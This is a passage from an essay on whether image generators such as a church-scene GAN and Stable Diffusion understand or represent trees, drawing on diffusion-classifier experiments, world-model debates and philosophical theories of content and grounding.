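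Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, developed nearly the same method as Li and colleagues at the same time and applied it to Google's Imagen as well. They don't recommend it as a practical classifier, and Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to label one ImageNet picture. The method is useful because it measures what a generator has learned without anyone having to judge its pictures.

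It can also test finer distinctions than which object a photograph shows. Winoground is a set of paired pictures whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model passes an example only if it picks the right caption for both pictures, so guessing gives 25 percent. Li and colleagues report 38.5 percent for Stable Diffusion and 33.0 for OpenCLIP, both far below the 89.5 for people. Stable Diffusion and this OpenCLIP model process captions with the same text network, so Stable Diffusion's advantage must come from how it connects the words to the picture.

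This partly meets the sorting standard. A tester could offer the captions "a tree" and "ivy" for pictures of bare oaks, green oaks and overgrown walls.

### Why a caption wins

The caption that helps the model most with the noise can be false. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 on pictures of two fruits or vegetables, such as a carrot and an aubergine, with captions like "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object". When the produce was naturally coloured, the method chose the right colour in only 21 percent of cases and the other object's colour in 64 percent. The word "carrot" already implies orange, so "orange" adds little, while "purple" helps with the aubergine. When the colours were unnatural, the method chose the right one 62 percent of the time. OpenCLIP did worse than Stable Diffusion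 on the natural colours, so the weakness isn't specific to generators.

An object's size also affects the result, because the method adds up the error over the whole picture. Clark and Jaini found that Imagen often attached the colour of the larger object to the smaller one. In scenes of two to five objects, Fathi and colleagues paired the correct caption with one that got a single object wrong. The diffusion classifier rejected the wrong caption 95 percent of the time when the error was about the largest object, but only 59 percent of the time when it was about a smaller one, compared with 77 percent for OpenCLIP. Word order also differed between the two conditions, but a further analysis suggested that size was the main cause.

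Backgrounds are the most worrying case for trees. The diffusion classifier scored 91.4 percent on photographs from 20 classes. When Fathi and colleagues tested it on versions with altered backgrounds, it scored 76.8 percent with conflicting colours and 72.4 percent with conflicting textures. OpenCLIP lost only 5.5 points with the colours and 7.4 with the textures. So the diffusion classifier might label a photograph of a churchyard "a tree" partly because that caption helps the model predict the noise over the lawn.

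The lawn may affect the result because the scoring rule gives every part of the picture equal weight, not because the generator's concept of a tree includes it. A different rule could give a different result with the same model. A tester could count only the errors inside the tree's outline and check whether "a tree" still beats "ivy". If it did, the reliance on the background would come mostly from the scoring rule; otherwise, the earlier success would have depended a good deal on the surroundings.

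### A missing concept or a missing outlet

Nobody can try any of this directly on the church generator, because it has no input for a photograph or a question. But its inability to recognize a tree doesn't show that it lacks the concept. Stable Diffusion already had the knowledge needed to label photographs, but there was no obvious way to use it for that until researchers devised one, without changing the model's weights.

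The comparison with a person who loses the power of speech has limits. We think such a person may still know what a tree is partly because they used to talk about trees, climb them and rake up their leaves. The church generator has no such history, since only the discarded discriminator ever received pictures. We can therefore use the idea of a missing outlet to answer an objection to the claim that the generator has the concept, but not as evidence for that claim.

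How much the missing input matters depends on what counts as understanding. If understanding is a matter of performance, a system that can only draw lacks most of what people mean by knowing trees. But if it depends on what the system has inside, the missing input only makes the system harder to test. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from the same system with extra resources attached, and anything added to let the church generator use its knowledge for more than drawing would be such a resource.

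Researchers could use existing methods to test whether a generator can help recognize trees. They would search for the internal values with which the generator best reproduces a given photograph, as Bau and colleagues did to find out what a GAN cannot draw. They would then check whether the tree units are high where the photograph shows trees. If so, the generator and the search procedure can recognize trees together, but this would not show which of them is responsible. As a control, the researchers could fit an equally simple classifier to the colours of the reproduced picture. If it found the trees just as well, the units would have contributed nothing. A classifier trained on the generator's internal values is probably using a distinction the generator already makes if it needs only ten labelled examples, but it may be learning that distinction itself if it needs ten thousand.

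A classifier fitted to the generator's units is unlikely to learn from them that trees need water, because the church photographs would look almost the same if that were false. The generator lacks this knowledge, so it would fail Davidson's demand for general beliefs even if it had more ways to use what it does know.

### Drawing well and reading badly

If a model can both interpret and produce material, one can compare how well it does each. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues argued that generative models can produce what they don't understand. They tested language and image models by having them choose the right answer from several options and answer questions about generated material. The models often matched or beat people at producing things but did worse than people on these tests.

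Jeong and colleagues point out a weakness in the image half of this evidence. Midjourney made the pictures, but other models, such as CLIP, matched them with labels. If Midjourney draws an oak and CLIP mislabels it, the error doesn't show that a model can draw something it can't recognize.

People are also an awkward standard of comparison. Most people recognize far more than they can draw, since drawing also takes a trained hand. A model that drew and recognized things equally well could therefore easily beat people at drawing and lose to them at recognition, so part of the paradox may come from the gap between people's own drawing and recognition.

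Jeong and colleagues removed the first problem by using one model for both jobs. They prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" and kept only the pictures that three people judged correct. Each model, used as a classifier, then had to pick out the original prompt from alternatives such as "right of" and "above". The models did well on their own pictures, and across models and tasks, the better they drew something, the better they recognized it (a correlation of 0.77). This contradicts the paradox, but some of the samples are tiny. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the position right in only 6 of 400 pictures, so its score for recognizing position depends on those six.

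The results were much worse on other models' pictures. Accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3, the version that draws best, fell by as much as 40 percentage points. It averaged 39 percent on standard sets of test pictures, compared with 43 percent for the older versions. Its ability to recognize a parking meter seems to depend on the meter being in its own glossy style. In Millikan's terms, that is poor evidence that it can recognize the same kind of thing again.

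Some of this failure came from the test method, however. The basic method gives all noise levels equal weight, and Stable Diffusion 3's results were very sensitive to that choice. Jeong and colleagues used 5 percent of the labelled test data to fit better weights and another 5 percent to check them. With the model itself unchanged, accuracy rose from 63 to 98 percent on a test of which colour belongs to which object, but only from 30 to 42 percent on a test of spatial relations. Equal weighting had therefore badly understated the model's ability with colours, while its weakness with positions largely remained after the correction.

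Unified multimodal models are built to both read and draw pictures, and tests from 2025 suggest that they are mostly better at reading. *GIR-Bench* (2025) reports a persistent gap between understanding and generation, with models tending to be better at recognizing a thing in a picture than at drawing it from a description that doesn't name it. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, taught models new facts through text and checked whether the models' pictures reflected those facts. The knowledge transferred poorly, though it transferred better when the model wrote out its reasoning before drawing. West and colleagues were therefore right that one system can differ in how well it draws and reads pictures, but drawing isn't always the stronger ability.

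The transfer test is close to what Millikan's account requires, since it checks whether something learned in one way can be used in another. A tester could also check whether a model recognizes and draws the same trees. Suppose it recognizes 70 of 100 unusual kinds of tree and can draw 60. If the two abilities were independent, it would manage both for about 42 kinds. If it could draw only trees it also recognized, it would manage both for 60. A count near 60 would suggest that the abilities have a common source, but the tester would have to allow for some trees being rarer in the training data and therefore harder both to recognize and to draw.

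### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A model that can answer questions may define a concept correctly and still misapply it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding". In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said, when asked, that the word didn't rhyme.

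The argument is that a teacher can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and the questions reveal most of these misunderstandings. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, its correct answers to the same questions don't support the conclusion that it grasps the concept.

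To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested how well the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The potemkin rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example, and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

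The figure of 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers in about 28 percent of cases. The rate is scaled so that 1 means guessing, and guessing between two possible answers is wrong half the time. That is still a high error rate for a model that has just given the right definition.

The comparison with people is more open to doubt. Students regularly recite the definition of irony and then call a rainy wedding day ironic. Showing that the models' errors are unlike human ones would require measuring how often people who define these concepts correctly then misapply them, and comparing the mistakes themselves. A definition may also be a poor choice of key question for a language model, since definitions are among the passages most likely to appear word for word in its training data. If so, the result discredits definitions as a test but doesn't show that the models lack the concepts. The models date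 from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current ones.

The design would suit a unified image model. A tester would ask the model what a tree is, then have it sort pictures of bare oaks, ivy and celery, draw a tree, and edit a picture of a shrub to make the shrub a tree. The pictures should all be clear cases. If the model defined a tree well but sorted the pictures badly, that would suggest that its words about trees and its handling of pictures depend on different things.

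### Whether a world model amounts to understanding

These tests all judge understanding by performance. Many researchers look instead for a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) collects statements that link world models to understanding. Andrew Ng, for example, argued in 2023 that language models build models of the world complex enough to give them some understanding of it. His main evidence was a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the positions of the pieces from the network's internal values, although nobody had shown it a board.

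Good performance doesn't guarantee that there is such a model. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study. He and his colleagues trained a network on directions around Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99 percent of the time. When they reconstructed the map implied by those routes, it contained roads that don't exist and cut diagonally across the street grid. When they closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell to about 67 percent, whereas a person with a real map in mind would take the next street.

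Gupta and Pruthi ask whether a perfect world model would be enough. They define one as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. They take one of their cases, a computer made of dominoes, from Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino stands up again after falling, so chains can carry signals, split, join and run in loops. The machine tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, one row falls, and if it finds none, another does.

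Suppose someone asks why a certain domino in the divisor row never fell. A system that tracked every domino could reply that its neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour before that, and so on back to the start. That answer would be true but would leave out the reason, which is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking the dominoes, however thoroughly, is not the same as understanding the machine. Wentworth's simulated forest has the same shortcoming.

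They consider the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if states can be as abstract as one likes, one can patch any failure of understanding by adding another state. The claim then becomes "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states", which is circular.

This complaint is more serious because the term "world model" is vague. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, the term often means only two learned functions, one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and one that predicts the reward. Elsewhere it means a general simulator that supports reasoning about causes and alternatives. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model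 as a compressed model of how physical states change, built with limited computing power. It treats understanding as the main purpose and prediction as a means to it, and warns that a video generator can be realistic without keeping track of hidden states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

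| Definition | Does the church generator qualify? | Does a video model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts next states and rewards from actions (narrow sense in Zidan and colleagues) | No, it has no actions or rewards | Not usually, since few predict rewards |
| Compressed model of how physical states change (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*) | No, its scenes do not change | Only if it tracks the states behind the pictures |
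| Representation of structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions (Zhu) | Perhaps, since its units represent parts of a scene | Probably |

The argument that a model understands because it has a world model is therefore incomplete until someone says which definition of "world model" they mean. Zhu's definition already mentions understanding, so using it could make the argument circular.

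There is still a good reply to Gupta and Pruthi. Whether a network has a state for primality is a matter of fact, even though someone describing it from the outside may choose any states they like. Suppose a network has learned to predict the domino machine. Researchers could train a probe for primality on some input numbers and test it on others. They could then change the internal value that the probe reads and see whether the network now predicts that the other row will fall. They could also rebuild the machine with rolling marbles and see whether the network learns to predict it sooner than an untrained one does. Any of these tests could fail, so the claim that the network has a state for primality is falsifiable. The claim isn't circular either, because a network could have a variable for primality and use it well or badly. Bau and colleagues tested the tree units in a similar way.

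Gupta and Pruthi may also judge the system that only tracks dominoes too harshly. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would happen if they were different. The domino tracker can answer many of these. If we remove one domino from the input row, leaving 640, it will correctly predict that the divisor row falls, because 640 is even. But it has to run through the whole cascade to make that prediction, and it would have to start again with the marbles.

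The reply includes the concession that having a world model isn't enough. The model also needs the right states, which depend on what one wants to understand. A video model that tracked every leaf in a storm would still need a state for the whole tree to connect a snapped trunk in one scene with a sawn one in another.

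## What the tree units are about

Suppose the church generator's tree units pass every test so far. They activate strongly for bare oaks as well as green ones and weakly for ivy and copper roofs, and switching them off removes the trees and nothing else. The units could still be about trees, about the way trees look in photographs, or about whatever the discriminator accepts beside a church. These nearly always occur together in the generator's pictures, so finding a closer match with trees wouldn't show which one the units are about.

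The difference matters because what a state is about, its content, settles when the state is mistaken. In this table, "correct" means that tree units with that content were right to be high:

| What the generator draws | About trees | About how trees look in photographs | About what the discriminator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary oak, which the discriminator accepts | Correct | Correct | Correct |
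| A green smear that the discriminator accepts | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| A lifelike bare larch that the discriminator rejects | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A convincing tree whose trunk could not hold up its crown | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |

Anyone who complains that a generator gets trees wrong has already assumed an answer to what its tree units are about, usually without noticing. Philosophers have tried to work out what a system's internal states are about from facts about the system itself, so that the answer doesn't depend on how people interpret its output.

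### What the units indicate

Fred Dretske started from the fact that some things reliably indicate others, as smoke indicates fire. In 1981, he defined a signal *r* as carrying the information that *s* is *F* when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. On the simplest theory of this kind, a state means whatever it indicates. Taken strictly, the church generator's tree units then mean nothing about trees, because their match with trees is far from perfect. That is easy to fix by asking only that the state make a tree much more likely.

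Timing is a bigger problem, because a generator's tree units are high before there is a picture. This order alone doesn't rule out indication, since a falling barometer indicates a storm that hasn't arrived. But the barometer and the storm have a common cause, while the tree units help cause the patch of picture they match. They are more like an oven dial, which reliably indicates the temperature the oven will soon reach without detecting any heat.

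A GAN's tree units are like a shopping list rather than a record of what was bought. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may be word for word the same. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping. Similarly, when researchers force door units on in the sky of a picture and no door appears, the error is in the picture rather than the units.

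The units also can't indicate an actual tree, because the churches and their gardens don't exist. At most, a high value indicates that the later layers are about to draw something that looks like a tree.

By 1988, Dretske had added a requirement about history. A state acquires content when learning gives it control over what a system does because of what the state indicates. The GAN's tree units don't meet this requirement, because the generator receives no photographs. No real tree ever raised their values, and training kept them because of their effects. A diffusion model does receive real photographs during training, mixed with noise. An actual oak can therefore affect its internal values through a photograph, and training strengthens the features that help it predict the noise over the oak. When the model later starts from pure noise, the same features act as a plan for the image, like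 those that located palm trees before any were visible. So by Dretske's standard, a diffusion model's features have a better claim to be about trees than the GAN's units do.

### Trees or convincing pictures of trees

Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" became a standard objection to such theories. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks it is a horse. Their "horse" state reliably occurs in response to horses and to cows on dark nights. If the state means what it reliably indicates, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person was right about the cow.

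The tree units have the same problem. Suppose that out of every 100 places where their activation is high, 85 become trees and 15 become dense ivy. High activation is then a correct sign of a tree 85 percent of the time, and of "tree or dense ivy" every time. If the units are about whatever they match best, they are about "tree or dense ivy", and the ivy no longer counts as an error. Widening the description in this way can remove any error.

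Fodor's answer was that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones. Cows sometimes make people think of horses only because horses do, but horses would still make people think of horses even if cows never did. Researchers could try a similar test with the ivy by training one copy of the generator further on photographs without trees and another on photographs without ivy. If the units stopped producing ivy in the first copy but kept producing trees in the second, that would favour "tree" over "tree or ivy" as what the units are about. This test only approximates Fodor's condition, which is about connections that hold now, because further training would change those connections.

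By the same reasoning, the units would be about photographs of trees rather than trees. Trees influenced the church generator only through photographs, so if photographs had no effect on the units, trees would have none either. But if every tree in the training photographs had been a good plastic copy, the photographs would have had the same effect. The units' connection with trees therefore depends on their connection with photographs, and not the other way round.

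This argument also applies to people, since trees affect human vision only through light that reaches the eye. A common reply is that people can also touch the bark, hear the leaves and read about trees, and all these routes have the tree in common. The church generator has only one route. A model trained on photographs, drawings, captions and sound has several, so a feature that responds to trees through all of them is harder to dismiss as a feature for a pattern of pixels. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found a similar unit in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. It responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

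### What training selected the units for

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea hold that a state's content depends on its function, or what it is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even if it does so reliably. A state whose function comes from evolution or learning can likewise fail to perform it, so these theories allow for states that misrepresent.

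Philosophers who explain content by function still disagree about which function counts. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Millikan holds that the content of the frog's internal state depends on what must be present for the rest of the frog to use that state successfully. That is food, so the frog is mistaken about the pellet. Neander holds that content depends on what evolution selected the frog's visual system to respond to. That is something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet, even though it isn't food. Fodor objected that facts about selection can't settle which content is correct, because nearly everything small, dark and moving in the frog's habitat was food.

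Training a GAN is a kind of selection, although it gradually adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. If more foliage beside a wall would have raised the discriminator's estimate that a picture is real, training slightly increases the activation of the tree units in places like that, or makes the later layers draw better foliage where that activation is high. After many thousands of such steps, the generator has tree units because they made the discriminator more likely to rate its pictures as real.

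That seems to support the last column of the table, but the discriminator kept changing as well. If the generator exploited a blind spot, such as by passing off a green smear as a bush, the discriminator's own training tended to remove it. Resemblance to the photographs worked against the early, middle and late discriminators. The units therefore most likely lasted because they produce things that look like photographed trees, in places where photographed trees tend to be. A trick that fooled only the final discriminator could also have lasted, since no later training corrected it.

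Neander's theory hardly applies to the tree units, because it is about states that respond to something perceived, and these units respond only to the earlier layers and, through them, to random numbers. Millikan's theory fits better, because it lets us ask what the later layers need in order to use the units successfully. Shea would ask which relation between the units and other things explains how the system produces the outcomes that training stabilized. Both questions lead to the match between the units and the tree-like parts of the picture.

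Neither functional theory needs real trees to explain the units, except as the reason the photographs look as they do. A frog that lives on pellets starves, so its success depends on eating food, not just things that look like food. Nothing comparable happens to a generator that draws trees too top-heavy to stand, as long as the discriminator can't detect the fault. The functional theories therefore support the middle column, which treats the units as something like an instruction to draw what a tree looks like in a photograph.

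This answer could change if a network needed information about real trees to get their appearance right. For example, a video model may predict a tree's fall better if one of its internal states tracks where the trunk has cracked, even while leaves hide the crack. If training strengthened that state because it tracked the crack, a theory based on function gives a reason to say the state is about the wood. Tests for hidden walls, depth and growth can therefore help show what a model's states are about, as well as how much the model knows.

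### Getting from numbers to trees

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about language models, which turn words into vectors (lists of numbers) and learn to predict each word from the words before it. The problem is how any of those numbers could be about a tree when they relate only to other numbers. It descends from Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each word leads only to more Chinese words.

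People use "grounding" for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a state for "tree" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Trees |
| Sensorimotor | Images of trees, or movements such as climbing |
| Relational | Other words or concepts, such as "leaf" and "wood" |
| Communicative | What other people in a conversation mean by "tree" |
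| Epistemic | A store of facts about trees |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If they are right, training an image model on pictures is not enough to make its representations refer to things in the world, since pictures are representations too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer sensory information than a language model, including the sound of leaves and the effort of climbing, and so better evidence about the world's structure. But it would still be predicting recordings from other recordings, and better evidence alone wouldn't make its states about trees.

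Their own solution, which is close to Dretske's and Millikan's, sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, even through a long chain, and the system must have a history that selected the state for carrying that information. Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text, just as most people can talk about uranium only because of others who have encountered it. For the second, the main argument relies on a later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness. Whether "oaks lose their leaves in winter" deserves a high rank depends on what oaks do, so this training can give a model's states functions that involve the world.

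People rank pictures from image generators too, but usually for beauty and for how well they match the prompt. A rater who approves a handsome oak is rewarding how it looks. If foresters ranked the pictures and rejected trees that couldn't grow, the training would reward something closer to facts about trees. In a later post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. But they also suggest that prediction alone is sometimes enough, as with networks that come to track the board in a game such as Othello. A video model could come to track the state of a half-hidden tree in the same way.

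The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a system's function determines what its parts can represent. He contrasts GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, with a chatbot for diagnosing patients. GPT-3 needs information about words like "rash", while the chatbot needs information about rashes, because a wrong diagnosis is a failure even if the conversation sounds right. People can use GPT-3 for medical questions, but on his account that use doesn't affect what its parts represent, because it didn't shape the system.

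By the same reasoning, the church generator has states about pictures of trees. A network trained to find diseased trees in photographs could have states about the trees themselves, even if it received the same photographs. If it labelled a healthy elm diseased because a dry week had turned the leaves yellow, the label would be wrong about the elm, even if the picture was typical of disease.

Butlin also argues that a machine can share human concepts without perceiving the things those concepts are about. He appeals both to deference to experts and to an idea of Fodor's and Millikan's, that people use one another somewhat as they use instruments. For example, someone who can't recognize a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews through a friend who mentions them. A text-to-image model is similarly connected to trees through the people who wrote its training captions, often with a tree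 in front of them. But Butlin thinks this connection helps only a system whose function already gives it states about the world, so captions alone may not be enough.

Others doubt that the problem has been solved or that it is framed correctly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem is unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on relations. It traces grounding to the marks people leave in language when they talk about things, and says that training turns these marks into stable numerical relations. In a comment on the later post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes changes nothing in principle.

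Stegemann is right about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states have content, which they say doesn't require a mind. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, makes the more awkward point that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If selection for success is enough, those states have content too. A defender can accept this, since it is no stranger for a controller to have a state about temperature than for a frog to have one about flies. But content then requires very little, and a tree unit that has it still lacks anything close to Davidson's network of beliefs.

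### Why divide the world at trees

A network's states might have content that matches no human word. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because a model's training and its conditions for success are so unlike a person's. The church generator, for example, might group trees, buses and scaffolding together as things that hide walls.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect otherwise. It holds that many different learners, given similar experience, will end up with much the same concepts, because the world favours some summaries over others. Let *X* be all the details of a thing and *Y* anything far away from it. A good summary *f* keeps what matters at a distance and drops the rest:

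$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Wentworth often uses the example of a gas in a box. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions quickly make it useless to know where each one started. After that, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. This is because of how gases behave, so it would be equally true for an alien physicist.

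In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth applies the idea to trees. The exact positions of the molecules in an oak, or the pattern of its bark, make no predictable difference to anything far away. But some facts about one oak, such as when it drops its leaves, are informative about distant oaks. The concept of a tree summarizes this information. A system with limited capacity tends to use such summaries because it can't pass every detail around. Millikan's account of substances is based on a similar idea.

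How far this applies to the church generator depends on what counts as "far away". Within one photograph, a tree gives information about the colour of the lawn and the direction of the shadows, but these are more closely tied to the season and the light than to trees. Trees become a useful class across many photographs, because the generator can draw thousands of different ones with the same weights. Even then, the useful summary is of how trees look. One reader of Wentworth's essay said that the network understands trees visually, which doesn't mean that "tree" would also be a natural concept for a system that learned from sounds or the positions of atoms.

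One objection is that human needs picked out the class. People evolved among trees, and climbed, burned and ate from them, which would explain why they find "tree" a natural concept. If other classes were just as useful but beyond human comprehension, people wouldn't notice that they lacked them. Human maps show rivers and usually leave out the rock formations beneath them, although both exist. Languages also group things differently. Danish, for example, uses *træ* for both a tree and wood.

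Wentworth could reply that Danes can easily tell a tree from a plank, so having one word doesn't mean having one concept. People who have never seen snow would also quickly recognize it as a kind of thing if they moved somewhere cold. The objection still shows that usefulness to people is weak evidence. Learners that don't share human needs would provide better evidence.

### Do different networks agree?

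Some of the evidence favours convergence. Classifiers of different designs repeatedly develop units for edges and curves. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. Linear maps could translate between their internal values, and larger models matched better. This match would be surprising if each network learned its own way of dividing the world into categories.

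In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato's cave, where prisoners know things only by their shadows. A photograph of an oak and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same tree. To compare a vision model *A* with a language model *B*, they took *n* pictures with captions and found the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in each model:

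$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of item *i*'s nearest neighbours in the vision model and the language model, respectively. If the neighbours of an oak are mostly maples and beeches in both, the oak contributes a high score. Better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. This is still far above the 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand items and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

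The models may also agree because people built them with similar designs and trained them on data from the same internet. The measurements can also mislead. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, whatever the networks have learned. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the networks still agreed somewhat about which items were neighbours.

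Different networks can also learn the same patterns, even when people don't use those patterns. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in ways people could barely notice and gave them labels that matched the alterations but looked wrong to people. Classifiers trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs, and networks of different designs tended to learn the same hidden patterns. Those patterns are really in the pictures and useful for sorting them, but they aren't human concepts.

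Disputed cases of trees would be more informative than an average over all cases. A reader of Wentworth's essay predicted that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about whether logs, saplings, petrified trunks and plastic Christmas trees count as trees. To test this, researchers could find the best direction for trees in each of ten networks, use it to rank a hundred such cases, and compare the rankings with one another and with rankings made by ten people. Because people also disagree about saplings, researchers should check whether the networks differ from people more than people differ from each other.

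Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle what the states are about. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure if the relations can be chosen freely. A network's states could therefore have the same structure as trees and as many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a match in structure helps determine what a state is about only if the state also has the right causes and history. Convergence can explain why a network has a state for trees rather than one for trees and buses together, but it doesn't make that state about trees rather than pictures of trees.

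### Living among trees

Some people would say that all this misses what matters, because a machine has never stood under a tree. In the Harvard Gazette, the philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a related point about understanding in general. When someone says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin and have perhaps been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. Genuine understanding, she says, requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

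Her example combines several things that can occur separately. Knowing about weather involves having beliefs. Feeling rain is an experience, and being annoyed by it requires caring whether you get wet. Being conscious means that there is something it is like to be you, for example when you smell pine. Consciousness is also different from having the concept of a tree, so an argument that a generator isn't conscious shows that it lacks the concept only if we add the premise that concepts require consciousness.

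The same article mentions Putnam's ant, whose path in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill. Its line isn't a picture of him because it has no connection with him. The article says the ant would need to know about Churchill, but a security camera can take a picture of him without knowing anything about him. The generator's trees are connected with real trees through the photographs, so the ant is a poor comparison for the generator.

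In another example, from 1981, Putnam imagined people on a planet without trees who find what looks to us like a picture of a tree but is really the result of spilled paint. One of them forms a mental image exactly like one that someone on Earth has of a tree. Putnam argues that this image doesn't represent a tree, because nothing connects it with trees. The person is conscious, and the image may be as vivid as anyone's, so experience isn't enough for having the concept.

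Experience of trees doesn't seem necessary either. Someone who grew up at a polar research station and read about forests could wonder how tall oaks grow, and their question would be about oaks. Butlin makes a similar point with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and still understood English well enough to become an author. Some philosophers think that a few concepts, such as those of pain or of how red looks, require experience of the thing itself. Even if they are right, "tree" is unlikely to be such a concept, since a sighted gardener and a blind botanist experience trees very differently and can still disagree about the same tree.

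A defender of Chen could say that Keller and the polar reader were able to borrow concepts because they had bodies and had lived in the world. That is a better argument than the one from rain on the skin. It supports a claim about action and its consequences, because someone who acts on the world can find out that they were wrong about it. The church generator can't do this, but a robot that pruned apple trees could if its training depended on whether the trees bore fruit. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that adding a robotic body to a language model gives it no new ability to refer, but they find more promise in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links images and language with actions and whether they succeed.

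The case for having states about trees would be much stronger for such a robot than for the church generator, but the argument would give no reason to think that the robot feels the bark. Switching units off and on also can't tell us whether a generator is conscious, because the trees would disappear from the picture whether or not the network experienced anything. That question needs a theory of consciousness and a different kind of evidence.
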